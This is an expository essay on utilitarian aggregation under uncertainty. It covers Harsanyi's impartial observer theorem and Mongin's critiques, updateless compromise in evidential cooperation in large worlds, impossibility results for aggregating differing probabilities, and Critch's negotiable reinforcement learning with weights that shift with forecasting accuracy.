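Mongin's *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (2001) recounts that the economist William Vickrey had already sketched the argument in a single paragraph in 1945. Vickrey imagined someone who chooses an economy to join and has an equal chance of landing in each member's position. Suppose half the members of one economy earn $10,000 and half earn $90,000, while everyone in another earns $45,000. If the newcomer's utility is the square root of her income, her expected utility is 200 in the unequal economy and about 212 in the equal one. She joins the equal one, although her expected income would be $5,000 higher in the other.

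Vickrey's newcomer doesn't know her income, but she keeps her own attitude to risk. People who use his method will therefore all reach the same ranking only if they share the same attitude to risk. Mongin also doubts that someone who judges every position by her own tastes is impartial. From 1955 on, Harsanyi described an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being in each person's position with that person's tastes.

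Mongin reconstructs the argument from four premises:

- Rationality: the observer's preferences over lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms. The prizes are pairs such as "the pool, as Bob", which means that the town builds the pool and she has Bob's position and tastes.
- Equal chance: she ranks policies morally in the same order as she would rank equal chances of living under them as each person.
- Acceptance: when she compares two outcomes from the same person's position, she ranks them as that person does.
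- Uniformity: all observers have the same preferences over these lotteries.

Let v(x, j) be the observer's utility for outcome x as person j. With n people, an equal chance of being each of them has the expected utility

W(x) = (1/n)·[v(x, 1) + ... + v(x, n)].

Acceptance implies that v(x, j) ranks outcomes as person j does, so v(x, j) is a utility function for j. If acceptance also covers lotteries over outcomes, v(x, j) is a VNM utility function for j. The observer therefore maximizes average utility, which ranks outcomes the same way as total utility when the number of people is fixed.

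The aggregation theorem assumes that a group has preferences of its own, which many people doubt. The veil-of-ignorance argument only requires one person, the observer, to rank gambles. It also explains why each person's weight is 1/n, since that is the observer's chance of being that person.

### Comparing one life with another

The observer needs a common unit for everyone's utilities. In the town that has to choose between a park, a library and a pool, Ann's utilities are 1, 0 and 0.6, and Bob's are 0, 3 and 1. Multiplying Ann's numbers by 100 changes the option with the highest total from the library to the park. Acceptance doesn't determine the scale, because it only concerns comparisons within one person's position.

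We could find out by asking the observer about other gambles. If she is indifferent between the park and the library when she has a three-quarters chance of being Ann, then she considers Bob's stake three times as large as Ann's, as in the original numbers. But her answer for equal chances is the moral judgment we wanted from the argument. The veil of ignorance turns the town's problem into a question about her preferences, and someone who doesn't know how to weigh Ann's interests against Bob's may be just as unsure which gamble she would prefer.

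Harsanyi thought such questions have objective answers. He interpreted "as Bob" to mean "under the influence of the factors that determine Bob's preferences". An observer who knew enough psychology could then work out how satisfied she would be as Bob, and any other observer with the same knowledge would reach the same answer.

Mongin is willing to grant the psychology, but he denies that it makes observers agree. He adapts a fable by La Fontaine about a rich, worried banker and a poor, light-hearted shoemaker. Each may understand both lives perfectly and still prefer the other's. Without uniformity, each observer maximizes her own average. One might consider Bob's stake three times Ann's and build the library, while another considers it half Ann's and builds the park. Both assume an equal chance of being Ann or Bob, so neither is biased in Harsanyi's sense.

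### Attitudes to risk behind the veil

Sen's objection that VNM utility need not measure welfare applies here too, and the economist John Roemer has developed it against the impartial observer argument. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) show in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism* that the problem remains even if welfare is fully comparable. They suppose that each person has an objective amount of utility in every outcome. In their model, an observer with an equal chance of being anyone ranks outcomes by the sum of g(b) over all people, where b is a person's objective amount and g is some increasing function. The function g need not be a straight line. If it is the square root, the observer agrees with the council that preferred 36 units each for Ann and Bob to 100 for Ann and none for Bob.

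Blackorby and colleagues can derive the utilitarian ranking only by limiting what the observer knows. They assume that she can't distinguish the true amounts from the same amounts measured with a different unit and zero point, both shared by everyone. Her ranking must then stay the same if, for example, everyone's number rises by 100. With square roots the ranking changes, because the equal outcome now scores about 23.3 and the unequal one 24.1. Only a straight line keeps the ranking the same under every such change. But Blackorby and colleagues consider the restriction arbitrary, because it makes the observer ignore morally relevant information.

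Mongin suggests a different reply to Sen. If strength of preference is as basic as preference itself, further axioms can single out the VNM functions as the right measure. This would still not settle how to compare different people's units.

### Are the chances equal?

Harsanyi equated impartiality with ignorance of one's own position, and then equated that ignorance with an equal chance of being in each position. Mongin finds neither step logically compelling and considers the second especially easy to criticize. The second step relies on the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely if there is no reason to favor any of them. One problem is that the probabilities depend on how we list the possibilities. If Ann and Carol have the same tastes and Bob has different ones, Ann's tastes get a probability of two thirds when each person is equally likely, but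 one half when each set of tastes is equally likely.

The philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice also starts from people who don't know their place in society, rejected the use of probabilities behind the veil. His difference principle favors the worst-off position. With the town's original numbers, this means building the pool if utility levels are comparable, because the lowest utility is 0.6 with the pool and 0 with either alternative.

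Mongin points out that one can reject equal chances without going this far. An observer who doesn't know who she will be can still assign a subjective probability to being each person, as she would to anything else she doesn't know. Her ranking is then still a weighted sum, but the weights may be unequal and may differ between observers. This seems easier to defend than ignoring probabilities. Ranking options only by their worst position would mean choosing the pool over the library even if a million residents shared Bob's tastes and only one shared Ann's.

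Another reply is that equal chances express equal respect for everyone, and are not meant to describe what an ignorant person should believe. This makes the premise more plausible but weakens the argument, because the veil of ignorance contributes much less to the conclusion if equal treatment is already a premise. Mongin thinks the argument is most interesting as an attempt to derive equal treatment from ignorance alone.

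### The cake machine

An agent under ECL doesn't need to care about impartiality, but it may have its own reason to choose weights early. In one of Oesterheld's examples, agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. They know that on day two each will get two buttons for a distant machine that makes only one flavor. Each can press only one button, either to send itself one unit of cake or to send the other agent 1.2 units. They can't communicate, but they reason in exactly the same way. On day one they don't know the flavor, and we can assume both are equally likely.

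Agent 1's utility is 2s + v and agent 2's is s + 2v, where s and v are the amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake the agent receives. Suppose they adopt the plain sum of these functions on day one and the machine turns out to make vanilla. Agent 1 sends 1.2 units to agent 2, because this adds 2.4 to the sum, while keeping its own unit would add only 1. Agent 2 keeps its unit, because this adds 2, while sending cake to agent 1 would add only 1.2. Agent 2 ends up with 2.2 units of vanilla, worth 4.4 to it, and agent 1 gets nothing. If the machine makes strawberry, the positions are reversed.

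Alternatively, the agents could wait until they know the flavor. Oesterheld suggests that if it is vanilla, doubling agent 1's weight may seem more natural. Variance normalization would also recommend this. With the doubled weight, a unit of vanilla adds 2 to the weighted sum no matter who eats it, so each agent sends 1.2 units to the other.

| | Agent 1's utility if vanilla | Agent 2's utility if vanilla | Each agent's expected utility on day one |
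|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Weights reset on day two | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Equal weights from day one | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

On day one, both agents prefer to fix equal weights permanently. Resetting the weights later is wasteful because the agent who prefers the machine's flavor then sends its cake to the agent who values that flavor half as much. Equal weights can also benefit both agents when the odds are uneven. Agent 1 expects more from equal weights than from no compromise if the probability of strawberry is above 29%, and agent 2 does if it is below 71%.

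On day two, however, agent 1 knows that the machine makes vanilla, and it could get 1 instead of 0 by pressing the other button. Correlation with agent 2 doesn't change this, because agent 2 sends its unit to itself whether it follows the day-one agreement or abandons all compromise. Agent 1 would therefore lose no cake if agent 2 reasoned the same way and abandoned the agreement too. Even an evidential reasoner has no reason to comply if it evaluates its options only on day two.

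An agent that keeps the agreement anyway is updateless, meaning that it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its situation, even if what it learns is unfavorable. Oesterheld concludes that agents should commit in advance to deciding this way, because otherwise they can expect at most 1.8. He also regards information that would shift the weights as potentially harmful, and recommends convincing other cooperators to become updateless before they encounter it.

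### One machine or many

Oesterheld doubts that such news will often matter much for ECL. To change the weights considerably, an agent would need to know what choices cooperators face across the whole multiverse and how those choices affect different values. Suppose there are a million cake machines in distant places, half making vanilla and half strawberry, and both agents care about cake everywhere. Agent 1 then learns almost nothing about its total from finding out that the nearest machine makes vanilla. It loses here but gains where agents like itself and agent 2 have a strawberry machine. Following equal weights everywhere gives each set of values an average of 2.2 per machine, so agent 1 can accept the local loss without being updateless.

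This doesn't help with discoveries that affect every place at once. In another of Oesterheld's examples, there may be a hidden way to reprogram parts of the multiverse using a resource that all civilizations share. Whoever discovers it can do an enormous amount for any set of values, and may be tempted to stop compromising. Before the discovery, each civilization would have wanted the eventual discoverer to use it for everyone's goals.

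### How a prior enters the weights

Oesterheld notes that an original position, in which we don't know our place in the multiverse or our resources, supports giving equal weight to all utility functions, and that updatelessness makes this argument more appealing. But he points out that removing the weights only shifts the problem to the choice of units.

A formula makes the difficulty clear. Let πⱼ be the observer's probability of being person j, and let uⱼ be any VNM utility function for j. If acceptance covers lotteries, the observer's utility for being j is kⱼ·uⱼ plus a constant, where kⱼ converts j's unit into hers. The weight on uⱼ is then

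λⱼ = πⱼ·kⱼ.

A prior over positions determines πⱼ but not kⱼ. If we divide uⱼ by 100, kⱼ becomes 100 times as large and the observer's ranking stays the same. But if she has no view about kⱼ, she cannot work out which policy to choose just from knowing that she has an equal chance of being anyone.

In the cake machine example, it seems natural to give both agents the same unit because their tastes mirror each other. If we multiplied agent 2's utilities by 10 and took the plain sum again, both agents would send every cake to agent 2, whatever its flavor, although the odds would still be even. The unit need not be very exact, since on the original scales any weight for agent 2 between 0.6 and 1.67 times agent 1's leads to the same policy as equal weights. When tastes and opportunities do not mirror each other, there may be no natural starting point.

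The agents can still compare the policies on day one without a common unit. Each knows its own tastes, so it can calculate on its own scale that 2.2 is better than 1.5. An agent that also sets aside its values can't do this. Before it knows whether it prefers strawberry or vanilla, it has no utility function of its own with which to calculate an expected value. Like Harsanyi's observer, it needs preferences between being a satisfied strawberry lover and being a satisfied vanilla lover, and this raises the dispute about the banker and the shoemaker again.

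A bargaining solution can also use a prior without requiring common units. Treutlein adapts a proposal that Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten made in 1972 for bargainers who don't know each other's types. An agent's type consists of its values and its options for serving each type's values. The solution maximizes the product of all the types' gains over the disagreement point, with each gain raised to the power of that type's prior probability. The choice of units doesn't affect the outcome, as with the ordinary Nash solution.

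Treutlein gives two reasons for using the prior as the exponent. A type with a higher prior can expect to occupy more universes, so it seems fair for it to have more influence. The result also doesn't depend on how finely we distinguish types. If we split a type with probability 1/3 into two otherwise identical types with probability 1/6 each, their gains together contribute the same factor to the product as before.

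The difference between an exponent and a multiplier can be large. In the game with Alice and Bob, giving Alice twice Bob's exponent lowered his weight only from 1.92 to 1.82. Using probabilities of 2/3 for Alice and 1/3 for Bob as multipliers in a sum would instead halve his weight to 0.96, which is less than he could accept.

### How much an agent should set aside

Treutlein evaluates a compromise after each agent has learned its own type but before it learns anyone else's. This allows him to model agents with different beliefs, which he considers an important aspect of ECL. In one of his examples, three agents each have an even chance of being either of two types. Before learning its own type, an agent expects 1.5 agents of each type. Afterwards, it expects two of its own type, including itself, and one of the other, so what the other type can produce counts for less.

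If an agent's type includes the flavor of the cake machine, evaluating the compromise at this point rules out the day-one policy, because a strawberry lover with a vanilla machine would get 0 under it and 1 without a compromise. With no compromise as the disagreement point, the Nash solution on day two is the exchange that gives the agents 1.2 and 2.4, which is also the result of resetting the weights. Under Treutlein's choice, therefore, no agent has to accept a known loss, but each gives up the extra 0.4 it could have expected on day one. He treats this as a modelling choice and leaves open whether agents should, in principle, update on their type.

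Whether people accept a compromise can depend on how much they know about who they are. With equal weights, Alice gets 14 and Bob gets 2, which is less than the 3.16 he could get on his own. Someone who had an even chance of being Alice or Bob, and who accepted their units as comparable, would expect 8 from equal weights, about 7.58 from the Nash solution and 6.58 from no compromise. That person would therefore choose equal weights, which Bob would reject once he knew who he was.

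CLR's post on cooperation heuristics gives the example of two brothers sharing a pizza, one of whom is hungrier and likes pizza more. If they had agreed on a split before knowing which of them would be hungrier, they might have promised the hungrier one the larger share, even though equal halves may seem fair. How much someone likes pizza depends partly on genes and upbringing, so this veil covers tastes as well as circumstances.

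The post, which warns that its discussion of updatelessness is probably confused in parts, raises the question of when the agreement should date from. It could be the moment when an agent first understood enough decision theory to see the benefits of committing. It could also be a "logical prior" about how easily different values can be served, from before the agent had worked out any of the implications. These starting points can lead to different weights, and agents who choose different ones will not maximize the same sum. (The parties may also disagree about the probabilities themselves, which raises separate problems.)

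According to the post, agents on Earth have no true original position short of that logical prior. Even people who have given the matter little thought probably have a rough idea of whether their values would gain from an updateless compromise. In the cake machine example, a slight hint about the flavor would not matter much, since agent 1 still expects to gain if the probability of strawberry is 40%. But if you commit because you suspect you will be on the winning side, the post argues, your decision is only weak evidence about what agents who suspect the opposite will do. If those agents stay out, the winners lose the concessions that would have made the compromise worthwhile.

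The post is therefore skeptical of using updateless compromise for ECL. It also questions whether people could stick to such a compromise after learning that they had lost. It still suggests that it may be reasonable to commit to a conditional policy of acting as if one had committed earlier if further thought shows that the earlier commitment would have been rational.

Agents who actually committed on day one have the clearest reason to comply, because the commitment was in their interest when they made it. It is more controversial whether an agent should honor a commitment that it could have made but didn't. An agent that has always had its current values could never have bargained without them. It can still accept a local loss in exchange for gains for the same values elsewhere, as the strawberry lover does when there are many machines. But a strawberry lover gains nothing, by its own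 standards, from the fact that it might have preferred vanilla.

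## Parties who hold different probabilities

Agents who choose a compromise before they know their circumstances can still disagree about how likely those circumstances are. Harsanyi's theorem allows people to want different things but requires them to assign the same probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, consider this restrictive because people who share goals such as peace and prosperity often have very different views about how to achieve them.

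In Leonard Savage's 1954 version of expected utility theory, an option assigns an outcome to each state of the world, such as rain or dry weather. Each person has her own probabilities for the states and her own utility function, and ranks options by their expected utility.

### Why one bet is enough to cause a conflict

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. As in the concert example, each of them cares only about their own ticket, which has a utility of 1. If the group is to maximize expected utility, it needs its own probability of rain, r. Two comparisons determine what r must be:

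- Ann gets a ticket if it rains, or she gets one with a 90% chance from a lottery machine whose odds everyone accepts. Ann is indifferent, and so is Bob, who gets nothing either way. By Pareto indifference, the group must be indifferent too. If it values Ann's ticket at all, r is 0.9.
- Bob gets a ticket if it rains, or he gets one with a 10% chance from the machine. Both are again indifferent, so if the group values Bob's ticket at all, r is 0.1.

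The group can therefore value at most one of the two tickets. If it values only Ann's, it must also share her forecast.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility result of this kind in 1979, and Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) proved one in Savage's framework. His *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives the simplest version, which covers two people. Suppose the two have different probabilities, and neither person's utility function is a rescaled or reversed copy of the other's. Under Semistrong Pareto, the group must then adopt one person's probabilities and utility function. Pareto indifference also allows it to adopt one person's probabilities and reverse that person's preferences. No group can satisfy Strong Pareto, because the person whose preferences it adopts may be indifferent between two options when the other person is not.

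Weakening expected utility theory does not seem to help much. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, proves an impossibility result for a wide class of preferences under uncertainty. The only exception is when everyone maximizes expected utility with the same beliefs.

With more than two people, there are exceptions that don't involve a dictator. Suppose four people cover every combination of the two forecasts and the two tastes, so that one of them, for example, shares Ann's forecast but wants Bob to have a ticket. The sum of their expected utilities ranks options the same way as a group that puts the chance of rain at 50% and values both tickets equally. The earlier argument fails here because someone with the opposite forecast also wants Ann to have her ticket.

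### A duel that both sides want

One response to the impossibility is to question whether the group should always respect unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, although either can back down. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting, and −5 to losing and dying. Each also believes he has at least an 85% chance of winning, so he expects a utility of at least 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1 from the duel. Both therefore prefer to fight.

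Both want to fight only because they disagree about who will win. Mongin called this spurious unanimity, where people's conflicting tastes and beliefs cancel out and give them the same preference. If both thought the odds were even, each would expect a utility of −2 and neither would want to fight. If the group weights their utilities equally, the duel has a total utility of −4 whoever wins, so the group prefers no duel whatever probability it assigns to each result. The ex ante Pareto principle nevertheless requires the group to prefer the duel, because both duelists do.

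Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the gentlemen's agreement gives society no reason to endorse the duel, not that the duel should be stopped. Their example resembles a 1968 example by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which every expert on a panel prefers option a to option b, but b has the higher expected utility when it is calculated from the experts' average probabilities and average utilities. Raiffa thought the averages were a better guide than the experts' unanimous preference.

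### Averaging beliefs and values separately

Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict Pareto indifference to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If all individuals are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. This condition applies to Harsanyi's lotteries but not to the duel.

They prove that the restricted condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the individual probabilities. The part about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem, but the part about probabilities is more surprising, because the condition doesn't apply to events whose probabilities people disagree about.

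The proof starts from an event E to which every individual assigns a probability of one half. Take two outcomes x and y that the group doesn't consider equally good. One option gives x if E happens and y otherwise, and another gives y if E happens and x otherwise. Everyone is indifferent between these options, so the group must be indifferent too, and therefore also assigns E a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues assume that events can be divided as finely as one likes, which lets them extend the result to all other events. The group's probability for any event is then a linear function of the individuals' probabilities for it.

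The weights on the parties' probabilities need not match the weights on their utilities. For example, a group could use Ann's probabilities and Bob's utilities. The theorem also allows negative weights and dictators, although stronger conditions can rule them out.

When such a group learns something, its beliefs shift towards those of whichever member thought it more likely. Suppose the group gives Ann's and Bob's probabilities equal weight, and Ann thinks rain is nine times as likely as Bob does. If it rains, Bayes' rule requires the group to give Ann's probabilities for everything else nine times the weight of Bob's. The weights on their utilities stay the same, so Ann's better forecast doesn't give her more influence over the group's goals.

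### Weights that follow the evidence

The other response keeps the ex ante Pareto principle and gives up the single group belief. The group adds up expected utilities that each party calculates from its own probabilities:

λ1·E1[u1] + ... + λn·En[un].

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017) studies this rule for two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. They must choose a policy, which tells the machine what to do after each thing it might observe. The paper shows that a policy is Pareto optimal by the parties' own expectations exactly when it maximizes such a sum. The proof is close to Harsanyi's because the machine can randomize between policies, which makes the set of attainable expectations convex.

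Suppose the machine makes one observation o and then chooses an action a. Party i's expected utility from the policy is the sum, over all possible observations, of Pᵢ(o) multiplied by what the party expects once the machine has seen o and done a. The action for rain affects only the terms for rain, so the machine can choose each action separately. After observing o, it should maximize

λ1·P1(o)·E1[u1 | o, a] + ... + λn·Pn(o)·En[un | o, a].

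Party i's weight is now proportional to λᵢ·Pᵢ(o). If Ann and Bob start with equal weights, rain shifts them to 9:1 and dry weather shifts them to 1:9. If everyone gives o the same probability, the weights don't change, which is Harsanyi's case. Critch proves the result for any sequence of observations and actions. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) presents it again with an experiment.

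In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. The robot could always split the cake, or it could give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green.

| | Alice, by her own beliefs | Bob, by his own beliefs | Each of them, by the average belief |
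|---|---|---|---|
| Always split | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Winner takes the cake | 27 | 27 | 15 |

Both prefer the second policy, which is effectively a bet on the colour. No fixed weights can produce it. A robot with fixed weights gives Bob everything if Alice's share of the total weight is below one third, splits the cake if her share is between one third and two thirds, and gives Alice everything if it is above two thirds. Two options tie at exactly one third and at exactly two thirds, but Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that one party still gets less than 27. With shifting weights, Alice has 90% of the total weight once the colour turns out to be red, so she gets the cake.

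A group that averages beliefs and utilities separately always splits the cake, although each party expects 7 units less from the split than from the bet. The group can defend this choice by saying that the bet destroys value, since the utilities add up to 30 after the bet and 40 after a split. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, propose a rule that combines the sum of the parties' own expectations with an expected utility based on one social belief. If the parties are weighted equally and the social belief is the average of theirs, a mixture of this kind favours the bet when the parties' own expectations get more than about 42% of the weight.

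Mongin shows that if the group uses the parties' own expectations, its preferences do not determine its probabilities. In the ticket example, with equal weights, the group values Ann's ticket nine times as much as Bob's in the rain, although neither of them cares about the weather. The group's choices fit a 50% chance of rain if Ann's ticket has a utility of 1.8 in the rain and 0.2 in dry weather. They fit a 90% chance equally well if her ticket has a utility of 1 in both cases. For this reason, Mongin doubts that this solution still counts as Bayesian.

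Critch also describes the machine as behaving as if it were unsure which party is right, both about how the world works and about which goals to pursue. On this description, rain is evidence for both Ann's forecast and her values. He calls this a fiction, and it is an odd one, since wanting a concert ticket has nothing to do with predicting the weather. The machine favours Ann after rain because both parties wanted that arrangement beforehand.

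### How far the weights can move

Small differences in forecasts can produce enormous differences in weight. Suppose Ann gives rain a 60% chance every day, Bob gives it 50%, and both treat the days as independent. They start with equal weights, and Bob agrees to let the weights shift with forecasting accuracy because he expects to gain. If it rains on 60 of the first 100 days, Ann's weight is about 7.5 times Bob's. If it rains on 600 of the first 1,000 days, it is more than 500 million times his.

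Desai and colleagues observed such a shift in a simulated grid world, where an agent moves one square at a time. The first party wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second party wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that moves fail 20% of the time. In a world where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The second party had given eight successes in a row a probability of about 17%, so the first party's relative weight had grown sixfold. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first party immediately lost all its weight because it had considered failure impossible.

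Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing party still expected at each step. The second party's expectation dropped sharply once the agent turned away from goal 2. They point out that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. An updateless party would keep to the policy, but one that re-evaluates the policy after each observation has no reason to.

### Agents who share neither evidence nor priors

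Distant agents can disagree because they have seen different evidence or because they started from different priors (the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence). These two kinds of disagreement should be handled differently.

If the agents share a prior and differ only in their evidence, their weights don't need to shift. Before observing anything, they agreed on the probability of each possible observation, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to a joint plan that specifies how each agent responds to what she observes. The agents also shouldn't bet on such a disagreement. If Bob learns that Ann's 90% forecast comes from a weather report he hasn't read, he should revise his own forecast.

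Critch therefore assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own, and he calls this assumption critical. He suggests that a party with less evidence might give up some of its weight in exchange for what the other knows. Agents under ECL can't make that trade or check whether they would still disagree afterward. But they know that the others reason much as they do, so an opposite conclusion is more likely to rest on evidence they lack.

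Pitis (2023) objects in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that the bargain in Desai and colleagues' work is socially suboptimal when the agent who acts is better informed than the parties it serves. If the robot knows that red and green are equally likely, it knows that the bet is worth only 15 to each party on average. Pitis concludes that it is worth trying to unify the parties' probabilities. This advice is sensible when the probabilities differ because the parties have different evidence, and an agent under ECL will usually know more about her own surroundings than distant parties do.

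When the parties have different priors, they may have no further evidence to pool, and a bargain is better suited to a sum of each party's expected utility under its own beliefs. A party joins only if it expects, by its own beliefs, to gain. An agent that serves Ann's values but acts on an average belief may spend resources on projects that Ann thinks will probably fail, and the parties could then find a different arrangement that they all prefer. The duel is not an objection to using this sum when the parties only want their own preferences satisfied, since both gentlemen would reject a compromise that forbade the duel.

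The agents can follow this rule without contact if their utilities are additively separable, because each agent can apply the formula to her own observations and nobody has to collect on a bet. But she has to know the probability that every other party's prior assigned to those observations, as well as what each party values. Averaging priors and utilities separately requires less information, because she needs to know only the average prior and the weighted sum of utilities, not which beliefs go with which values. This is a considerable advantage for agents who can only guess at the other parties' beliefs and values, and who may not even know who their partners are.

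The choice between the two rules matters less if beliefs and values are unrelated across the population. In the example with four people, every taste occurred equally often with every forecast, so adding up each person's expected utility under their own beliefs gave the same result as taking the expectation of their summed utilities under the average belief. The same holds for any number of parties if the weights are also unrelated to beliefs. After rain, the parties who predicted it gain weight, but they have the same mix of goals as everyone else, so the balance between goals doesn't change.

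An agent's history may shape both what she values and what she expects, so agents with unusual goals may also have unusual priors. The Center on Long-Term Risk's argument that values vary independently of decision procedures therefore may not extend to priors. To the extent that the parties' priors differ, they have to choose between a compromise based on a single coherent set of probabilities and one that is Pareto efficient by each party's own expectations.

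## Working out the shared objective without communication

Before distant agents can combine their beliefs and values, each has to estimate whose beliefs and values the compromise includes, how common and powerful the supporters of each value system are, what those supporters want, and which rule they will choose for setting the weights. Each agent starts from different evidence, so their estimates will differ.

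### What an agent has to estimate

Oesterheld lists several conditions for taking part. The supporters of a value system must care about what happens far away, because we can't help agents who are indifferent to our part of the universe. We must also be able to find out what they want and provide it. He thinks we can get at least weak evidence about their values, mainly from evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution, since the pressures that shaped human values may have operated elsewhere.

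CLR's post on cooperation heuristics describes further differences that complicate the estimates. Agents in many places probably know simple value systems such as utilitarianism, while only a few know parochial ones. Some values are easier to serve than others. An agent in a world where everyone wants the same things has little basis for guessing what else people might want. Later civilizations may also contain more agents who think about ECL, so the mix of participants could differ from the mix of values in any one place.

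Oesterheld points out that even a party with a high weight has little influence if others are unsure what it wants. Suppose party 1 has a weight of 0.4 and party 2 has a weight of 0.1. One project would certainly give party 2 a unit of utility, which adds 0.1 to the weighted sum. Another has a 60% chance of giving party 1 a unit and a 40% chance of taking one away, which adds only 0.4 · (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.08 in expectation. An agent who maximizes the expected sum would choose the first project.

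Including more value systems doesn't necessarily increase the gains. CLR's post argues that each additional one takes a share of everyone's attention, and that studying obscure values takes effort that could go into serving familiar ones. It recommends concentrating on value systems we know from Earth. If distant agents reason the same way, they will concentrate on the values they know.

### A model with types

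Treutlein models this uncertainty with types, a method that Harsanyi introduced in 1967 for games in which players don't know each other's goals. Each of the n players represents a civilization in its own universe. Players know n and their own type, meaning their values and options, but not the other players' types. They have a common prior over all the ways types could be distributed, and each updates it on its own type. Treutlein also assumes that utilities are additively separable, and that a player's beliefs and actions depend only on its type.

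Let p(s | t) be the probability that a player of type t assigns to any other player's being of type s. A plan tells each type what to do. Under a given plan, let g(s, t) be the utility that one player of type s produces for the values of type t. With m types, a player of type t has the expected utility

EU(t) = g(t, t) + (n − 1)·[p(1 | t)·g(1, t) + ... + p(m | t)·g(m, t)].

The first term is what the player does for its own values, and the rest is what it expects from the other n − 1 players. If n is large, the first term hardly matters.

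To find out when type t gains, let g₀(s, t) be the corresponding utility when all players pursue only their own values. We can subtract type t's expected utility in that case from the formula above, leave out the negligible first term and divide by n − 1. Type t then gains from the plan if

Σ p(s | t)·[g(s, t) − g₀(s, t)] > p(t | t)·[g₀(t, t) − g(t, t)],

where the sum covers every type s other than t. The left side is the expected gain from players with other values, and the right side is the expected loss from compromises by players who share type t's values.

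In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two equally likely types, and each player can produce either 2 units of utility for each type or 3 units for its own type and nothing for the other. With only one other player, each player expects 2 + 2 = 4 units if both compromise and 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 if both pursue their own values, so they have no reason to compromise. With ten other players, each expects 22 units from compromise and 18 without it. In a very large universe, players of type t gain from compromise if 2·p(s | t) > p(t | t), which means they think that fewer than two thirds of the others share their values.

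Not every player will reason superrationally or be similar enough to the rest. Treutlein shows how to account for this by giving less weight to types whose members are less likely to cooperate. Suppose half of the other players share your values, and you expect 90% of them to join the compromise but only 30% of the rest. Then 75% of those who join share your values, and you would lose in the previous example. In a large enough universe, only the ratio of the two percentages matters, as with Finnveden's correlations.

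A rare type can gain a great deal if everyone agrees on how rare it is. In another of Treutlein's examples, players of both types assign any other player a 75% chance of being type 1 and a 25% chance of being type 2. With diminishing returns and the types' probabilities as exponents in the Nash product, the Nash bargaining solution raises type 1's expected utility from 0.75 to about 0.92 and type 2's from 0.25 to about 0.39. The rare type gains proportionally more because so many players of the common type can help it.

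The model depends on the common prior, and Treutlein warns that without it the gains could shrink further or the analysis could break down completely. Another problem arises if there are about as many types as players, because each other type may then be so rare that (n − 1)·p(s | t) stays small even in a huge universe, and the situation again resembles a game with few players.

### How gains shrink with belief in the other type

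Players may think that others are likely to share their values, perhaps because whatever produced those values on one planet probably produced them on others. Treutlein examines how this affects two types that are equally common under the prior. Let q be the probability that a player assigns to any other player being of the opposite type.

Suppose each player has one unit of resources, and spending x units on either type's values produces √x units of utility. If every player spends x on the other type, each expects to receive from every other player

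(1 − q)·√(1 − x) + q·√x.

This is highest when x = q²/((1 − q)² + q²), which is also the Nash solution because the two types are in the same position. The table gives the gains over pursuing only one's own values, according to Treutlein's formulas. In the last two columns, utility is the logarithm of the resources spent.

| Belief in the other type (q) | Square root | Logarithm, 100 units each | Logarithm, a billion units each |
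|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.62% | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 0.14% | 0.7% | 4.3% |

With square-root utilities, halving a small q reduces the gain to about a quarter of its size, which Stuart Armstrong called a "double decrease". Each player expects less from the other type because it thinks fewer players belong to that type, and the best compromise also involves less help for the other type. At q = 10%, players spend only 1.2% of their resources on helping the other type.

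With logarithmic returns, the second effect almost disappears when resources are plentiful. The best compromise gives the other type's values a share q of each player's resources. At q = 10% and with a billion units, this share produces a utility of 18.4, compared with only 20.7 from all the resources. The gains therefore fall roughly in proportion to q. Treutlein relates this case to Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which reaching an agreement at all matters much more to everyone than getting a larger share. Depending on how quickly returns diminish, a weak belief in other value systems may rule out worthwhile trade or only reduce it.

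### What mismatched weights cost

In Treutlein's model, all players follow the same plan. Agents who estimate the weights separately may follow different plans, and if their utilities are separable and returns diminish smoothly, they then lose some of the possible gains.

Two agents each have one unit of resources to divide among three parties, with square-root returns as before. An agent who uses weights w1, w2 and w3 maximizes the weighted sum by giving party i a utility of wᵢ/√(w1² + w2² + w3²). In each row of the table, the two agents' weights average (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

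| Agent 1's weights | Agent 2's weights | Utilities of the parties | Gain if both used the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 1.298, 1.298, 0.649 | 2.7% |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.2 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.2 | 1.324, 1.324, 0.662 | 0.7% |
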